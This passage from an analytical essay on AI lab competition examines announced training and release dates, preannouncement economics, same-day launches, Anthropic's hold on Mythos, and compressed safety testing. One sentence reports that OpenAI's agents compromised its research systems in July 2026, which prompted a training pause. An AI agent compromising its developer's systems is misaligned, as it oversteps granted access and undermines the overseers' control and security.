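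Checking the 14-day wait would take more work, because an evaluator would need a record of every job that used the new model and a way to judge each job's purpose. If researchers asked the model to find errors in the software that trains Claude, for example, that might make training safer, but it might also make it faster. At present, Anthropic decides how to classify such research. Tech Trenches found nothing in the essay about anyone checking the 14 days.

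Better evidence could change what rivals do. Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 50% chance Anthropic will keep to its waiting periods. Anthropic will say it has kept to them whether or not it has, so its word alone should not change that estimate. If an independent evaluator would catch a breach 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean report should raise the estimate to 83%. OpenAI would then have less reason to fear that it would be waiting alone. Anthropic would also run a real risk of embarrassment if it started early, so it would have more reason to keep its promise.

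Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by offering six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the company decides what access METR gets. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before their November report, and the company redacted the most important evidence, saying the information could help competitors. An evaluator who sees everything but can publish little may reassure Anthropic's managers but not OpenAI.

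A start date should be easier to publish than research results, because it reveals little about how a model works. Rivals could use it to estimate roughly when the next model will arrive, but Anthropic has already told them to expect training in January.

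## Do announced release dates deter or provoke rivals?

Anthropic named only a month for the start of training. Many firms go further and announce a sale date before the product is ready, which economists call preannouncement. In the computer industry, a product that then arrives very late or never is called vaporware.

### Why firms announce early

A firm may announce early so that customers wait instead of buying from someone else. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) models customers who can buy an existing product now or wait for a better one, but won't buy twice. Suppose having today's phone this year is worth £30 to a customer, and next year's phone is worth £50 more to her than today's. She should wait, because she gives up £30 and gains £50.

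A seller wants a buyer to wait for its new phone even if the phone will be mediocre, so if it sells only once, she should ignore what it says. A firm that will launch again has a reputation to protect. Suppose a false claim brings it 200 extra customers now, at a profit of £5 each, but loses it 100 customers at its next launch. Those customers would be worth £15 each if the next product is good and £5 if it is poor. A firm that is sure its next product will be good tells the truth, because lying would gain it £1,000 now but lose it £1,500 later. If it is sure the product will be poor, it would lose only £500 later, so it lies. The firm breaks even on lying when the chance of a good product is 50%.

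Preannouncements benefit customers overall in this model, because customers allow for the lies and still learn something. The US Justice Department, by contrast, argued in its case against IBM that the company had announced its System/360 computers prematurely to hurt competitors. Franklin Fisher, an economist who testified for IBM, and his co-authors replied that a firm that made false announcements would soon lose its credibility.

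Even a truthful announcement can harm some people if a product is more useful when others have it too. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) shows that a preannouncement can decide whether a new technology replaces an old one. If enough buyers wait for the new technology, the old one loses support, and people who already own it or would have preferred it are worse off. Dranove and Gandal (2003), whose work Choi and colleagues cite, found that the announcement of DIVX, a rival disc format, slowed the adoption of DVDs, even though DIVX failed within about a year of its launch.

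An announcement can also be aimed at competitors. *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence* (Haan, 2003) models an established firm that may or may not be able to sell a new version, and a potential competitor that can't tell which. The firm claims to have a new version in either case, so the claim conveys no information, but a firm that kept quiet would reveal that it had no new version.

Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) also modelled false announcements that discourage competitors from developing their own products. They examined personal computer software and concluded that some firms had deliberately announced products too early. Intent is hard to establish from launch dates alone, because an honest firm that underestimates the work also misses its date.

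### Why they may keep quiet

When customers wait for a firm's next product, the firm loses sales of its current one, just as its competitors lose sales of theirs. Suppose an announcement persuades ten buyers to wait. If the firm has 20% of the market, about two of them would have bought from it and eight from competitors. If it has 80%, about eight would have bought from it. Bao (2008), in *Vaporware*, finds that misleading announcements are therefore profitable only for firms with a small enough market share and a large enough improvement to offer. This conflicts with the common view that vaporware is a tactic of dominant firms.

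Competitors can also use the advance warning that an announcement gives them. In a model by Heiko Gerlach (2004), an established firm that hears about a coming product cuts its prices to win customers first, so the newcomer may prefer to say nothing. An announcement may also suggest that a market is profitable. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* studies firms that each have a private estimate of a new market. If one firm stays silent, its rivals may doubt that the market is worth entering.

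A missed date can also damage a firm's reputation, although xAI's late safety framework shows that the damage may be slight. In *Vaporware*, Stephan Levy models firms whose customers don't know when an upgrade will arrive. In his model, firms announce the true date if they will release the upgrade fairly early and a false one if they will release it later. Two firms may therefore both announce "this spring" when only one of them plans to release its upgrade then.

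### When a date makes a rival hurry

Suppose B is developing a product that will be ready in week 12 and cost another 30 to finish. It will earn 70 if it reaches the market before A's product and 20 if it doesn't. B can launch earlier, but each week earlier costs an extra 10 in overtime and mistakes.

If A says nothing, B might think A equally likely to launch in any of the next 20 weeks. Launching in week 12 then gives B a 40% chance of being first and an average gain of 10 after costs. B doesn't hurry, because launching a week sooner would cost 10 and raise that chance by only five percentage points, which is worth 2.5.

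| A's announced date | B's best response | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Launches in week 12 | 10 on average |
| Week 4 | Gives up | 0 |
| Week 10 | Launches in week 9 | 10 |
| Week 20 | Launches in week 12 | 40 |

Announcing a week 4 release deters B, because B would have to cut nine weeks from its schedule to release first and would lose money by coming second. Announcing a week 10 release provokes B, because cutting three weeks now guarantees that B releases first. If A had kept quiet, it would probably have released in week 10, ahead of B. If A announces a week 20 release, B no longer fears being overtaken and could even spend a few more weeks testing.

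A might therefore be tempted to announce week 4 when it won't be ready until week 20. B should give up only if it is at least 80% sure the date is real, so a firm that has missed several dates will find it hard to deter anyone this way.

The example also assumes that B can still save money by giving up. If B had already spent the 30, it would earn 20 by coming second, so it would launch whatever A announced. Leading AI labs are usually in this position, because by the time one of them announces a launch, its rivals have paid for most of the work on their own next models. They can also sell a model profitably without being first. An announced date is therefore unlikely to make a leading lab give up, but it could make one hurry if its model is nearly ready.

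### Launches on the same day

On 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented its new Bing chatbot, Google hurriedly announced its own chatbot, Bard, which the public could not use until 21 March. The announcement gave people a reason to wait before switching to Bing. But Bard made a factual error in Google's promotional material, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February.

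Since then, rival labs have often launched within a day of each other. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual conference, whose date had long been public. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released or presented new models. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 minutes before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. and that Anthropic launched 15 minutes early.

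Some of these clusters would occur by chance. Suppose three labs each have 12 notable launches a year and pick days at random from the 150 or so Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays. Each pair of labs would then launch on the same day about once a year, for a total of about three coincidences across the three pairs. Including launches a day apart would raise the total to nearly seven. No published study seems to have tested whether real launches cluster more than chance would predict.

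Evidence that a company changed its release plan is more useful than a shared release date. In the February case, the reported change was 15 minutes, which could affect the headlines but not how well anyone tested a model. The timing of GPT-4o is suggestive, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had ever planned a different day.

A clearer reaction came in December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google released Gemini 3. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that executives went ahead even though some employees wanted more time to improve the model. OpenAI said it had been working on it for months. The company was reacting to a product already available to customers rather than to an announced release date. Labs often announce a launch only a few days ahead or not at all, which leaves rivals little time to react to the date.

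### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI did announce one model well ahead, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run. Altman had promised it for June 2025. That month he postponed it for what he called "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. In July, a week before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety testing and gave no replacement date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released it on 5 August (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025).

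Chinese companies did not hold back, and in July Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai all released strong open models. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wondered whether OpenAI had delayed its model partly to make it clearly better than these. If so, the rivals' launches influenced OpenAI's date more than the other way around. There is little reason to think the Chinese companies hurried because of OpenAI, since training a large model takes months and they had been releasing open models regularly before Altman named a date.

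Some customers may have waited, because a company that wants to run a model on its own computers has good reason to delay choosing one if a better model is a month away. A year later, Moonshot gave customers a similar reason to wait. Its model Kimi K3 was already available as an online service when the company said it would release the weights by 27 July 2026, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

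### A date for automated research

In October 2025 OpenAI announced dates for abilities instead of products. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports that he also warned, "we may totally fail at this goal". These were forecasts, so missing the dates would not have broken a promise.

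On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, a research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. By mid-August, AI agents at the company were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked. People still set the priorities and had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI kept March 2028 as its date for the automated researcher.

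"Intern-level" could have meant several things in October 2025, so OpenAI had some freedom to decide what would count. That made the date easier to meet but less useful to a rival trying to estimate how far ahead OpenAI would be.

The goals don't seem to have discouraged any leading lab. Amodei called for slower progress six days after OpenAI announced its success, but he didn't take Anthropic out of the race. The 2028 date is more likely to provoke rivals than deter them. A lab that expects to automate research a few months after OpenAI has a strong reason to hurry if it thinks the first lab to succeed will widen its lead over the others. Even a lab further behind can use the automation it already has, so it has little to gain by giving up.

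### What Anthropic gave up by holding back Mythos

Anthropic held back a finished model in 2026 without naming a release date. On 7 April it revealed Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not make the model generally available, citing its large increase in capabilities. Only selected partners working on cyber defence could use it. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic said its eventual goal was for customers to use models of this class safely, which would first require better safeguards.

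On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, less than three months after it had judged all existing safeguards insufficient (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). Customers had known about the model for only two months. Anthropic first had models of this class in February, so it held them back for about four months.

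While defending Anthropic against a critic in October, Amodei wrote of the hold, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*. He has an obvious interest in making the sacrifice sound large. The hold didn't stop Anthropic from using the model in its own research, so the company probably gave up more of its lead in sales than in technology. Still, businesses that would have switched to Anthropic in March for a much better model couldn't do so until June.

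The April announcement may have won some of that back by persuading customers to wait. It also gave rivals evidence that such hacking abilities were achievable. Anthropic said that by October the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. There is no way to tell how much the announcement contributed, because other labs were already trying to improve their models' programming skills, which tends to improve hacking ability too.

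Because Anthropic tied the release of Fable 5 to safeguards, rivals couldn't time a launch for the week before. If it had promised in April to release the model on 9 June, a competitor with a nearly finished model would have had two months to release first, and Anthropic's staff would have been under pressure to declare the safeguards ready by that date.

### Do launch dates shorten safety testing?

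The launch of GPT-4o is the best-documented example of that pressure. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety testing into a single week to meet the May launch date, and that employees were invited to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. The testers knew the launch date before the public did, so a date can create pressure without being announced.

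Testing times also fell more generally. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, whereas one person who had tested GPT-4 had been given six months. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That is plausible for routine checks, but testers can find some dangers only by experimenting with a model, which still takes time. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

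OpenAI's other decisions show that a company can put safety ahead of a date. It postponed its open-weight model a week before the planned launch, though Altman must have expected some embarrassment. OpenAI had more reason than usual to finish testing, because a company can't take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them. In July 2026, after its agents compromised its research systems, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, even though its research-intern goal was due in September.

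### Would a minimum testing period help?

A lab could protect its testers by publishing a rule that every new model must spend at least 30 days in safety testing before release. This would be a voluntary version of Hassabis's proposal to send models to a standards body 30 days before launch. Outsiders could check that the lab followed the rule if an independent tester published the date it first received the finished model.

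Such a rule could hurt a lab that adopts it alone. Suppose two labs will be ready at the same time, being first is worth 50, and either can launch two weeks early by cutting its testing, which lowers its payoff by 20. If both launch early or neither does, each has an even chance of being first.

| What each lab gains (A, B) | B tests in full | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A tests in full | 25, 25 | 0, 30 |
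| A hurries | 30, 0 | 5, 5 |

Each lab does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and gain 5. If A then commits to full testing, its gain falls only from 5 to 0, because the rush had already used up most of the benefit of being first. But B's gain rises from 5 to 30, so A loses little money but more of its market position. If the law required both labs to test fully, each would gain 25.

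A lab can reduce the disadvantage by publishing how long its testing period lasts but not when it starts. Rivals would then know that the lab couldn't launch a model within 30 days of finishing it, but they wouldn't know which week it planned to launch. This makes the rule harder to check during testing, though the tester could still publish the dates afterwards.

A lab that is waiting for test results could use its chips for other work. OpenAI reported that when it restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026 for security reasons, the computing power it used for experiments with that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the difference. Using chips this way would reduce what a lab loses during a testing period, but it also means that the period would do little to slow AI development as a whole.

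Managers might also treat 30 days of testing as enough and book the launch for day 31, so the rule should also require a condition, such as an outside tester's confirmation that its main questions have been answered. If a rival then launched on day 10, the lab's managers could not shorten the tests without publicly breaking the rule. An exception for careless competitors would put managers back under pressure to shorten the tests when another lab was most reckless. OpenAI kept such an exception in April 2025, when it said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.
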